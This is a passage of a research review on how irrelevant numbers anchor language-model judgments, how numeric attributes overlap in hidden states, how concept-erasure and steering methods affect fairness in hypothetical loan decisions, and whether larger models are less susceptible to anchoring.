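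With the standard prompt, the average grade starts 0.245 above the pass mark and falls by 0.429, which takes it below the mark. With the warning, the grade falls slightly more, but it starts 0.5 above the mark and stays above it. The prior score therefore changes the decision only with the standard prompt. Real systems usually act on a single grade, so some individual decisions would differ from those in the table.

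For the same reason, the average shift does not reliably predict how many decisions change. Gemma-2-9B's average grade fell about a quarter as much as DeepSeek-R1's (0.072 against 0.269), but its acceptance rate fell more (5.74 percentage points against 4.40). More of Gemma's grades were probably close to 4.0.

A shift can also change what a system does without changing the model's preferred answer. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a hypothetical customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. If an irrelevant detail lowers the probability from 83% to 77%, the request goes to a person even though automatic handling is still the model's first choice. Prices and prison sentences have no such threshold, so if a shop or court used the model's number directly, even a small shift would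 change how much someone pays or how long they serve.

All these results come from experiments, and none documents a real decision that a stray number changed. The closest is a test by Kapetanovic and colleagues on 441 stored cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules, although the anchor was a category label rather than a number. The original classifier had mislabelled 222 of the cases. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. The original classifier had labelled the other 219 cases correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the team put a wrong label in the prompt. When the prompt warned the model to disregard earlier results, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

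## Changing one numerical attribute without changing others

A user can delete an unrelated number, such as a slot-machine result, from a prompt, but numbers that describe the case are harder to deal with. For example, a lender might want a model to consider how long an applicant has been employed but ignore the applicant's age, and the two usually rise together. One proposed solution is to alter the model's hidden states so that age no longer affects its decision. This is only useful if the alteration doesn't also change how the model represents length of employment, and experiments on other pairs of attributes suggest that it may.

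### Moving a birth year also moves a death year

The concern goes back to Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They found directions along which the hidden states of Llama 2 vary with one attribute, using the kind of probe that Takagi and colleagues later adopted. They then pushed hidden states along these directions, as 峰岸 and colleagues later did with Diana Mosley's year of birth. Without a push, the 13B model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Increasingly strong pushes along one birth-year direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012, and pushes the other way changed it to 1882 and 1880. The control was coarse for some attributes. For example, a strong push along a population direction gave the German town of Zittau 7.5 billion inhabitants.

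Heinzerling and Inui then applied the same pushes while asking about a different attribute. For 100 people or places per attribute, they correlated the strength of the push with the model's answer. In the 13B model, pushes along the birth-year direction had an average correlation of 0.84 with the birth years the model gave, but also 0.68 with the death years. These are the averages over all the attributes they tested:

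| Model | Correlation with targeted attribute | Correlation with other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Like the correlations in the few-shot experiment, these measure how consistently the answers moved, not how far.

Some of these side effects may be correct. Popper died in 1994, so a model that has just moved his birth to 2012 should change his death year too. Heinzerling and Inui raise this point themselves, but it can't explain the averages, which include many pairs of attributes with little real connection, such as elevation and population. They hypothesize that the 7B model represents many quantities along shared directions for "small" and "large", which the context then turns into a year or a population, and that the 13B model combines these with more specific directions. They say this hypothesis needs more work.

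### Testing a probe on the wrong attribute

Takagi and colleagues measured the overlap without editing anything. They fitted a probe to each attribute, then tested the probes on 402 people and 777 places for which the public database Wikidata lists every attribute they needed. For people, these were the years of birth and death and the year they started work. For places, they were area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude.

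This let the team apply the probe for one attribute to a question about another. For example, they could ask a model for the population of Texas and use the area probe on the resulting hidden state. If the model represented area and population separately, the probe's estimates should correlate with population across places only as strongly as area itself does.

Area does follow population to some extent. In a larger sample of 9,722 places, the two had a rank correlation of 0.574. Among 8,094 people, birth year and start of work had a correlation of 0.980. The team allowed for these natural correlations with two partial correlations. For a probe trained on attribute s and tested against another attribute t, they are

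fidelity = r(estimate when the question is about s, true s | true t)

contamination = r(estimate when the question is about t, true t | true s)

If a probe has high fidelity, its output varies with the attribute it is meant to measure, even among people or places that are similar in the other attribute. If it has high contamination, its output varies with the other attribute, even among people or places that are similar in the first.

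The "contamination" measure uses hidden states from questions about population, so it shows that the directions the probe learned for area also vary with population on those questions. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests that a place's population distorts the probe's estimate when the question is about area. Detecting that distortion would require asking about area and correlating the probe's estimate with population.

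### Closer together in the model than in the world

The raw correlations between probe estimates and true values broadly followed those in the real world, but some were implausibly strong. In the clearest case, on questions about people's birth years, the probe trained on when people started work gave more accurate estimates than the probe trained on birth years. Area, population and latitude were also more strongly linked in some models than in the real world.

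Suppose the area probe's estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with true area, and its errors are unrelated to population. Since true area and population have a correlation of 0.574, the estimates should have a correlation of about 0.8 × 0.574, or 0.46, with population. If the correlation is higher, the probe must be picking up something about population besides area.

Takagi and colleagues conclude that models encode the natural correlations but tend to amplify them. This claim is about overlapping directions in the hidden states, so it doesn't imply that the models overestimate how populous large places are. Researchers could test that by asking a model for the area and population of each place and checking whether its answers correlate more strongly than 0.574.

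Asking about a specific attribute made the probes more accurate but did not reduce their correlation with other attributes. When the prompt contained only a name, such as "Texas", the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.74 with their own attribute and 0.21 with the others. When the prompt asked a full question, these averages rose to 0.82 and 0.25.

### Birth year dominates start of work

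The overlap was also lopsided. For Llama 3.1 8B, the partial correlations at different layers fell in these ranges:

| Probe trained on | Tested against | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | Peaks above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

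The probe for the year a person started work follows birth years better than it follows the year work started, and the area probe also picks up a good deal about population. The team proposes that models store widely repeated facts more firmly, and that the representation of a less familiar attribute mixes with what the model remembers about a related one. This seems plausible, since most biographies give a year of birth but few state when the person started work, so a model may have to infer the second from the first.

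The figures for people need some caution because birth year and start of work have a natural correlation of 0.98. Birth year accounts for 96% of the variation in the ranks of the start of work, so the partial correlations depend on the remaining 4%. A tiny error in a raw correlation can then change the result noticeably. For example, if a birth-year probe's estimates have a correlation of 0.90 with birth year and 0.89 with start of work, its fidelity is about 0.31. If the second correlation were 0.88, the fidelity would be about 0.40. The same asymmetry did appear in Qwen2.5-32B, however. The figures for places are less sensitive to such errors because area accounts for only about a third of the variation in population ranks.

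If the asymmetry carries over to interventions, an edit aimed at the start of work should disturb birth years more than an edit aimed at birth years disturbs the start of work. Takagi and colleagues did not test this because they only read the hidden states.

### Removing age from a loan model

A hypothetical loan model shows what overlap can do to an edit. Suppose that an applicant's age moves the hidden state along a direction a, and length of employment moves it along a direction e, each one unit long. The cosine of the angle between them measures their overlap. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. With a cosine of 0.6, we can write

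a = (1, 0) and e = (0.6, 0.8)

Removing the age direction means setting the first coordinate to 0, which turns the employment direction e into (0, 0.8). Its squared length falls from 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%.

Let A be an applicant's age and E the length of employment, both measured from the average. The hidden state is A × a + E × e. If later layers read the length of employment along e, they obtain E + 0.6A before the edit and 0.64E after it. Before the edit, the reading overstates how long older applicants have been employed. The edit removes this error, but each year of employment now counts for 36% less, so someone employed for ten years longer than average looks like someone employed for 6.4 years longer.

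This loss is easy to repair. A developer could retrain the later layers to scale the reading back up, or the edit could remove A × a and leave E × e unchanged. Mathematicians call the second option an oblique projection because it moves the hidden state at a slant to the space that remains, instead of at a right angle to it.

A correlation between age and employment among the applicants themselves is a harder problem. Suppose that length of employment rises steadily with age, from an average of 8 years at 35 to 20 years at 60, and that two applicants aged 35 and 60 have both been employed for ten years. An edit that stops any linear probe from estimating age must also remove the part of employment length that age predicts, because a probe could otherwise use it to estimate age. If the hidden state contains only these two quantities, only the difference from the average for the applicant's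 age remains: +2 years for the younger applicant and −10 for the older one. The model now treats two people with the same employment record differently because of their ages, even though its hidden states are no longer correlated with age.

No choice of projection avoids this, because keeping the actual ten years means keeping a clue to age. More generally, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) state in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that perfect removal and perfect preservation are incompatible when the information a developer wants to keep is statistically entangled with the attribute to remove.

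### What newer methods can separate

Researchers have nonetheless become better at limiting the damage to other attributes. A common starting point is LEACE (2023), a method that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the hidden states as little as possible. It doesn't account for which other information the user needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses this with SPLICE, which uses an oblique projection to remove one concept while exactly preserving the covariance between the hidden states and another concept.

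They tested it on gender, which a word can convey as a fact ("waitress" means a woman) or as a stereotype ("plumber" suggests a man). The team gave Llama models unfinished sentences about people in various professions and measured the odds that the models would continue with "he" rather than "she". The figures below are the factors by which these odds grew when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rose by one unit, so a factor of 1 means no effect.

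| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the factual effect. But with SPLICE, the factual effect still rose in Llama 2 7B and fell in Llama 3 8B, so preserving a covariance doesn't necessarily preserve a model's behaviour.

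These edits were to the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers. They also prove that if a developer retrains a final linear classifier without penalising large weights, every projection that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. This is because retraining can undo a change of scale, as in the loan example. The choice of projection matters most when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does when someone edits a large language model.

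Linear methods can also leave traces that a more flexible classifier could find. To address this, Simai and colleagues train a network to compress each hidden state into a version that is independent of the unwanted attribute but contains enough information to reconstruct the original once that attribute is added back. On short biographies processed by the language model BERT, classifiers could then identify a person's gender only about 56% of the time, roughly chance, but could still identify their profession 74% of the time. When two versions of the best earlier method removed a similar amount of gender information, classifiers identified profession 56% and 61% of the time. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the unwanted attribute is independent of everything else, which is not true of age or employment. In simulations, small departures from independence only slightly worsened the results.

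Steering, which pushes hidden states in a chosen direction instead of removing one, has had mixed results. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured the unintended effects of steering one behaviour on others. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of these side effects when each change was squared, which gives the most weight to large ones. But in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering improved every measure of dialect bias in all six models tested, while a score for matching standard English stayed within three percentage points of its original value.

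None of these methods was tested on a pair of numerical attributes like age and employment. Gender and dialect labels take only a few values, but a model may need to distinguish 34 years from 35. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed numerical attributes, the model's answers often jumped by decades.

### Did the edit change the age, or only the answer?

An edit to a model's activations might change its loan decision without changing the age it uses to decide. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how to check whether a model computes from the edited value. They trained models to keep a written record of a changing state, then altered the internal representation of one entry without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the models applied the next operation to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with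 about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next operation, the result changed to match, so the models were computing from the new value.

By contrast, the ordinary steering vectors in the two cases examined were far larger than the change a normal prompt typically produces at the same layer. The vector for verb tense in Qwen was 77 times as large, and the one for translation in Llama was 26 times as large. When the vectors were scaled down to the size of that typical change, they had almost no effect.

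The same approach would work for age. Suppose a researcher edits the model's hidden state so that it represents a 40-year-old applicant as 50, then asks how old the applicant will be at the end of a 10-year loan and of a 20-year loan. The answers should be 60 and 70. If the edit had only pushed the model towards larger numbers, the model would be unlikely to get both right. If the edit is instead meant to remove age, the researcher can check whether the model still answers questions about employment correctly but no longer adjusts its decisions for age.

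### Arbitrary numbers and group differences

Irrelevant numbers can make a model unfair in two ways, which require different evidence. One is arbitrary treatment, where two people with the same case get different results because of an irrelevant number. The other is group disparity, where the numbers vary with group membership, so one group does worse on average.

An irrelevant number can change individual scores without creating a disparity between groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank's model gives each loan a risk score from 0 to 100, and that the score has an anchoring index of 0.05 with respect to a number printed on the application form. If the bank assigns the numbers at random, two identical applicants with numbers 20 and 60 will get scores two points apart, but no group will do worse on average. If one branch's numbers average 20 and another's average 60, the branches'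 average scores will also differ by two points. If those branches serve different ethnic groups, the model will produce an ethnic disparity without any information about ethnicity. A few points can change a decision near a threshold.

The decision model Jev gave the same shoplifter a different sentence when the dice roll changed, which is experimental evidence of arbitrary treatment. The lower grades given after a random earlier score are weaker evidence, because mentioning a failed attempt also lowered grades.

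The closest evidence on group disparity comes from clues other than numbers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview. In simple tests, applications that differed only in signs of race or gender got similar results, provided the prompt warned against bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. A disparity also appeared when CVs had no name but mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, instead of Georgetown or Emory. Editing race directions, which the researchers had found using a separate set of prompts, reduced this disparity. This suggests that race was at least part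 of the cause, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

A number could act as a similar clue. A graduation year indicates roughly how old someone is, and a postcode may indicate their likely ethnicity. However, no experiment seems to have varied an irrelevant number with group membership and measured the resulting disparity.

Equal results on one set of prompts don't rule out a disparity on another. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White Americans. The approval rates showed no bias, but the average difference between the hidden states grew through most of the network. Adding multiples of that difference reversed nearly all decisions in one direction but far fewer in the other, and the more effective direction in Gemma was the opposite of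 that in Qwen2.5. Because the nonzero multiples ranged from 5 to 40, the experiment shows that a greatly exaggerated signal can change decisions, not that the names themselves did. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that another language model could rewrite the prompts until Gemma became biased against applicants with Black-associated names, even though the prompts didn't ask for a biased result.

Takagi and colleagues suggest that their findings could help make control of models fairer and more reliable, but they test neither fairness nor a method of control. Their experiment gives a reason to expect that editing one attribute will change others. It doesn't show that the overlap between attributes makes any decision unfair, or that reducing the overlap would make decisions fairer.

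### Editing the model or deleting the number

Deleting a plainly irrelevant number from the prompt, such as the form number in the bank's risk-scoring prompt, is better than any edit to the model. Deletion removes every effect of that number, requires no access to the hidden states and can't damage the representation of anything else.

Deletion is less effective when other details reveal the same information. Removing an applicant's age leaves the graduation year and the employment history, just as removing a name left the college in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks. Their internal edit could reach what the model inferred from these remaining clues. For each hidden state, it measured the position along a direction for race or gender and moved it to the midpoint m between the averages of the two groups:

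new hidden state = old hidden state + (m − old position) × direction

This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% in the Gemma-3 models. But a general test like MMLU can easily miss damage to one related attribute. If someone edited age in the same way, by moving every applicant to the position of an average age, MMLU wouldn't reveal that the model had started to undercount years of employment.

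An internal edit also requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model online seldom provide. Nor does the edit settle which information a decision should be allowed to use. A lender who considers length of employment relevant has to choose, as a matter of policy, whether to accept that older applicants will do better on it on average or to judge applicants relative to others their age.

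The lender can often avoid editing the model by dividing up the task. If the law requires applicants to be adults, ordinary software can check the date of birth and pass the model only the length of employment. The lender can then submit pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year and see whether the decisions change.

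## Whether larger models are less susceptible

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a larger model reduces the effect of irrelevant numbers that a user can't remove from a prompt. Most of it comes from models that differ in much more than size.

### Results for and against

Takagi and colleagues found that in each model family, the smaller model's answers followed the few-shot examples more consistently. In SynAnchors, the relative error after unrelated numbers was about five times as high in the two smallest models as in GPT-4o. Liu and Chu found that larger models were less prone to repeat a sentence from the prompt. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases, including anchoring, and concluded that larger models are generally more resistant.

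Other studies did not find larger or newer models to be much less susceptible. When Kapetanovic and colleagues put a random earlier grade in the prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 lowered their grades the most, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed its grades. In Yang's proofreading test, GPT-5.4 followed a suggested number of errors almost as closely as the older GPT-4o. Kukreja and colleagues found that a random word in the prompt influenced larger Cerebras-GPT models more than smaller ones.

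Results from the commercial models in these studies can't establish whether larger models are less susceptible, because the developers don't publish parameter counts. GPT-4o is presumably larger than GPT-4o-mini, but outsiders don't know by how much, or what else differs between them.

### Forty-five models, family by family

Knipper and colleagues base their main conclusion about size on an average over all eight biases, which is a poor guide to anchoring because different biases can affect models differently. Of the six biases Kraishan tested, only anchoring shifted all seven models in the direction expected of people, and framing reliably shifted them the opposite way. But Knipper and colleagues also published separate anchoring scores, which allow comparisons within model families.

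The researchers wrote 40 anchoring scenarios, made 25 versions of each with different specifics, and presented every version at five levels of detail, for 5,000 prompts. In a typical scenario, the user has read that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased. The resistance score is 1 minus the share of biased answers.

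| Family | Resistance to anchoring, by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B 0.563, 1.5B 0.559, 3B 0.562, 7B 0.580, 14B 0.703, 32B 0.723, 72B 0.761 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B 0.643, 3B 0.535, 8B 0.542, 70B 0.664 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B 0.651, 4B 0.559, 12B 0.613 |
| Falcon3 | 3B 0.545, 7B 0.596, 10B 0.504 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B 0.627, 13B 0.600 |

Only Qwen2.5 fits the claim that larger models are less susceptible well, and even its scores barely change below 7 billion parameters. In Gemma 3, the smallest model was the most resistant. The 1B Llama model resisted irrelevant numbers better than the 3B and 8B models and almost as well as the 70B one.

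The scoring could account for some of this. It sorts answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and only biased answers lower the score. Suppose a small model gives unrelated answers to 30% of the questions and biased answers to half of the rest. It scores 0.65, while a larger model that always gives a relevant answer but is biased 40% of the time scores 0.60.

Ignorance, by contrast, can raise a model's bias score. A model that would put Florida's population at 500,000 even without an anchor counts as biased, because the score doesn't compare its answer with an unanchored one. Small models probably make both kinds of mistake more often, so their scores could be too high or too low.

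### Six older models and 101 possible answers

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) directly measures the shift between a low and a high anchor. Its latest version covers six older open models, none instruction-tuned. In one prompt, a spinner stops at 10, and the model has to judge whether the percentage of Asian countries in the UN is higher or lower than 10 before guessing the percentage. Participants in the original wheel experiment also had to compare an irrelevant number with the answer.

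There were five questions of this kind, each with two pairs of anchors. One pair was always 10 and 65. The other varied by question, from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90, but its anchors were also 55 points apart. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the 101 probabilities to add up to 1, and averaged the answers, weighted by probability. The anchoring index in the table is the average of each model's ten published shifts, divided by 55. The last column is the study's own sensitivity score.

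| Model | Approximate size (billions of parameters) | Average shift (points) | Range of shifts | Anchoring index | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 0.13 | −1.95 |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 1.3 | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.5 | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 0.44 | 9.83 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 0.10 | 5.89 |
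| Llama-2-7B | 7 | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 0.41 | 4.60 |

Neither the sensitivity scores nor the shifts support the usual claim that larger models are less susceptible. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B had higher sensitivity scores than the smallest models, and the two smallest models shifted less than half as far as Falcon, Gemma or Llama.

The smallest models may have shifted less because they could barely interpret the prompt. After an anchor of 10, GPT-Neo's expected answer for the share of UN members that are South American was 48%, when the true figure is about 6%. The published interval implies that its answers had a standard deviation of about 38 points, compared with 29 for a model that gave all 101 answers equal probability. A model with such inaccurate and scattered answers can have a low anchoring index without being good at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

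### Dividing the credit between parts of a prompt

Phi-2 has the second-highest sensitivity score but the smallest average shift, because the score also includes Banzhaf values. These estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes to an answer. They come from the study of voting power, where they measure how much difference each voter makes across all possible coalitions. Here the parts of the prompt take the place of voters.

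Suppose a prompt has only two fields, a question and an anchor, and a researcher wants to know how much the anchor contributes to the answer "60%". The researcher runs the model with every combination of fields and records the answer's log probability each time.

| Fields in the prompt | Log-probability of "60%" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −9 |
| Anchor only | −7 |
| Question only | −6 |
| Question and anchor | −3 |

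Adding the anchor raises the log-probability by 2 when the question is absent and by 3 when it is present. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average of the two, 2.5, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 12.

Valencia-Clavijo's prompts have four fields: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the anchor. The anchor's value is therefore an average over the eight combinations of the other three fields. Only one of the eight gives the complete prompt, and four lack the final question, so much of the value comes from fragments that no user would type, such as a prompt containing only the number.

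The study then averages the anchor's value over all 101 answers and subtracts the result for the low anchor from the result for the high one. This average doesn't show whether probability moved towards the anchor. The table shows two invented cases, each with only two possible answers that start equally likely. For simplicity, each change in the anchor's value equals the change in the answer's log-probability.

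| Change in anchor's value for "20%" | Change in anchor's value for "60%" | Average change | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Stays at 40 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | Rises from 40 to 55 |

In the first row, the high anchor makes both answers more likely, so the attributed contribution rises but the estimate doesn't change. In the second row, the estimate rises by 15 points but the average contribution stays the same. Something similar may have happened in GPT-Neo, whose expected answer rose with the high anchor in all ten comparisons even though the anchor's average contribution fell in eight. Valencia-Clavijo reasonably concludes that the shift in the answer and the attributed contribution capture different aspects of sensitivity, but only the shift measures anchoring.

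The sensitivity score gives the change in attributed contribution far more influence than the shift in the estimate. For Phi-2's estimate of the share of English-speaking countries, with anchors of 10 and 65, the shift of 2.1 points enters the formula as 0.021 and the change in contribution as 0.85. The formula also gives less weight to results that aren't statistically significant. The largest shift in the study, 53.3 points in Llama-2-7B, received at most a third of its full weight because the significance test compared average log-probabilities rather than expected answers. Valencia-Clavijo treats the score as descriptive and warns against using it as a general ranking of models.

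The ranking of models by susceptibility also changes with the anchors. With anchors of 10 and 65, the average shift was 24.1 points in Gemma-2B, 20.7 in Falcon-RW-1B and 15.1 in Llama-2-7B. With the other pairs, the averages were 24.5, 22.1 and 29.8, respectively. The largest model, Llama-2-7B, went from shifting least to shifting most, although the questions and the distance between the anchors stayed the same.

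### One question, 2,430 experiments

The anchors are only one of many choices a researcher makes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* demonstrates this with every combination of nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 specifications, or 270 for each model. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, where estimates differed by more than the anchors did. A researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by choosing among these specifications.

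Some of this range may be noise, since a chance difference of 3 between two estimates gives an index of 0.6 if the anchors are 5 apart, but only 0.06 if they are 50 apart. The paper calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. It also doesn't report results for each model separately, so it doesn't show whether the larger models were more resistant.

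Even real variation in the index can leave the ranking of models unchanged, as it would if a comparison question raised every model's index by 0.3. The ranking can change when an experimental choice affects some models more than others, as the change of anchors did with Llama-2-7B. A ranking from a single study could therefore depend on its particular prompts, and is convincing only if it stays the same across several reasonable versions of the experiment.

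An early test of GPT-3 shows that anchoring can depend heavily on the task. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) expected GPT-3 to know the answers to the usual anchoring questions, so they had it estimate the length of random strings of symbols. The prompt was computer code in which one line set an unrelated variable to a number from 10 to 29 or from 71 to 90, and GPT-3 had to give the length of a string of 40 to 60 characters on the next. The average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones, not a significant difference.

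In another version, the number was the length of an earlier string in the same prompt. The estimates moved away from the anchor, averaging 45.8 after short strings and 42.0 after long ones. GPT-3 may have judged the new string by contrast with the earlier one, although nobody tested this. Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 showed no anchoring effect.

This result is only weak evidence that size protects against anchoring, even though GPT-3 was one of the largest language models of its time. The model could estimate the length from the string itself, and it may have treated a separate variable in a program as irrelevant more readily than a number in ordinary prose. The researchers also recorded only the most probable answer to each prompt, so they would have missed any shift in probability that didn't change which answer was most probable.

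### What else changes with size

Larger models have usually learned more facts, so they may shift less just because they guess less often. Confidence also varies between models, and it doesn't always match knowledge. Owusu and colleagues note that confidently wrong models can resist an anchor, so a small, overconfident model might resist an irrelevant number better than a larger, better calibrated one.

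Post-training can greatly change a model's susceptibility without changing its size. In the circuit study, a high anchor lowered Qwen2.5-7B's logit for the correct option, relative to the anchor option, about three times as much after instruction tuning as before. Someone comparing a small base model with a large tuned one could easily mistake such an effect of tuning for an effect of size.

Training models to reason causes a similar problem. Knipper and colleagues tested four 32-billion-parameter models derived from Qwen2.5. The ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 0.723 for anchoring resistance, and the three reasoning models scored 0.695, 0.728 and 0.776. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by 0.081, more than the 0.058 difference between the ordinary 14B and 72B models. Because one reasoning model did worse than the ordinary version, the results don't show that reasoning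 itself improves resistance. Kraishan switched reasoning on and off within the same model and found no reliable benefit.

Training data may also matter. Gemma-2B and Phi-2 are about the same size and neither is instruction-tuned, but the average shift was 24.3 points for Gemma-2B and 5.6 for Phi-2. Microsoft trained Phi-2 on synthetic text and selected web pages, which could partly explain the difference, though the models also differ in other ways.

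Comparisons within one family are stronger because its models usually share a developer, a design, a way of splitting text into tokens and much of their training data. But models in a family can still differ in more than size. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by cutting down a larger model and training the result partly on the outputs of larger ones, so a comparison with Llama 3.1 8B reflects differences in training method as well as size.

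Comparing one smaller and one larger model from a family also gives only weak evidence. If size made no difference, the smaller model would still appear more susceptible in both of two such comparisons a quarter of the time. The seven Qwen2.5 models are more informative because they show whether susceptibility changes steadily across a wide range of sizes.

### Why different measures disagree

The ranking of models by susceptibility can depend on how a researcher measures the shift, even when the models and prompts are the same. Suppose three models answer a question after anchors of 20 and 80.

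- The steady model answers 50 without an anchor, 49 after the low anchor and 51 after the high one.
- The noisy model answers 30 or 70 at random, whatever the prompt contains.
- The copying model answers 50 without an anchor. With one, it repeats the anchor half the time and otherwise still answers 50.

| Measure | Steady model | Noisy model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the anchor | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 |
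| Relative error | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Anchoring index | 0.03 | 0 | 0.50 |

All the answers are to one question, so the true value is constant and a rank correlation can stand in for Takagi and colleagues' partial correlation, which controls for it. Each measure ranks a different model as the most susceptible. The correlation is highest for the steady model, whose answers always follow the order of the anchors, even if they differ only slightly. Relative error is highest for the noisy model, which ignores the anchor completely, and the anchoring index is highest for the copying model.

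The choice of measure affects comparisons between model sizes. Larger models tend to give more consistent and more accurate answers, which can make them look more resistant when measured by relative error and less resistant when measured by partial correlation. The anchoring index avoids both problems, but it can be close to 0 for a model that didn't understand the question.

### A test of size alone

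Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ only in size. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, come close because EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order. Ideally, a study would include several training runs at each size, since two runs can produce somewhat different models.

Every model would answer the same questions in four conditions: without the slot-machine sentence, with the number in that sentence masked, with a low number, and with a high number. The researcher would then calculate the signed shift over a fixed set of answers that excludes the anchors, to rule out exact copying. Repeating the test with and without a comparison question would also help, as would publishing the full list of versions in advance. Applying the same instruction tuning to every model afterwards would show whether post-training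 changes the pattern.

Some questions should be about invented quantities, because no model can have learned more than another about a fruit that doesn't exist. For real quantities, the researcher could compare a small and a large model on questions that both answer with equal certainty when the prompt doesn't contain the irrelevant number.

Comparing models on questions where they are equally unsure would show whether the larger model is less susceptible at the same level of uncertainty or is only unsure less often. Suppose that on an ordinary mix of questions, an irrelevant number shifts the small model's answers by an average of 8 years and the large model's by 4, but shifts both by 6 years on questions where they are equally unsure. The large model would be the better choice for the ordinary mix because it is unsure less often. But someone who asked only about obscure dates, where both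 models have to guess, would gain nothing from the extra size.
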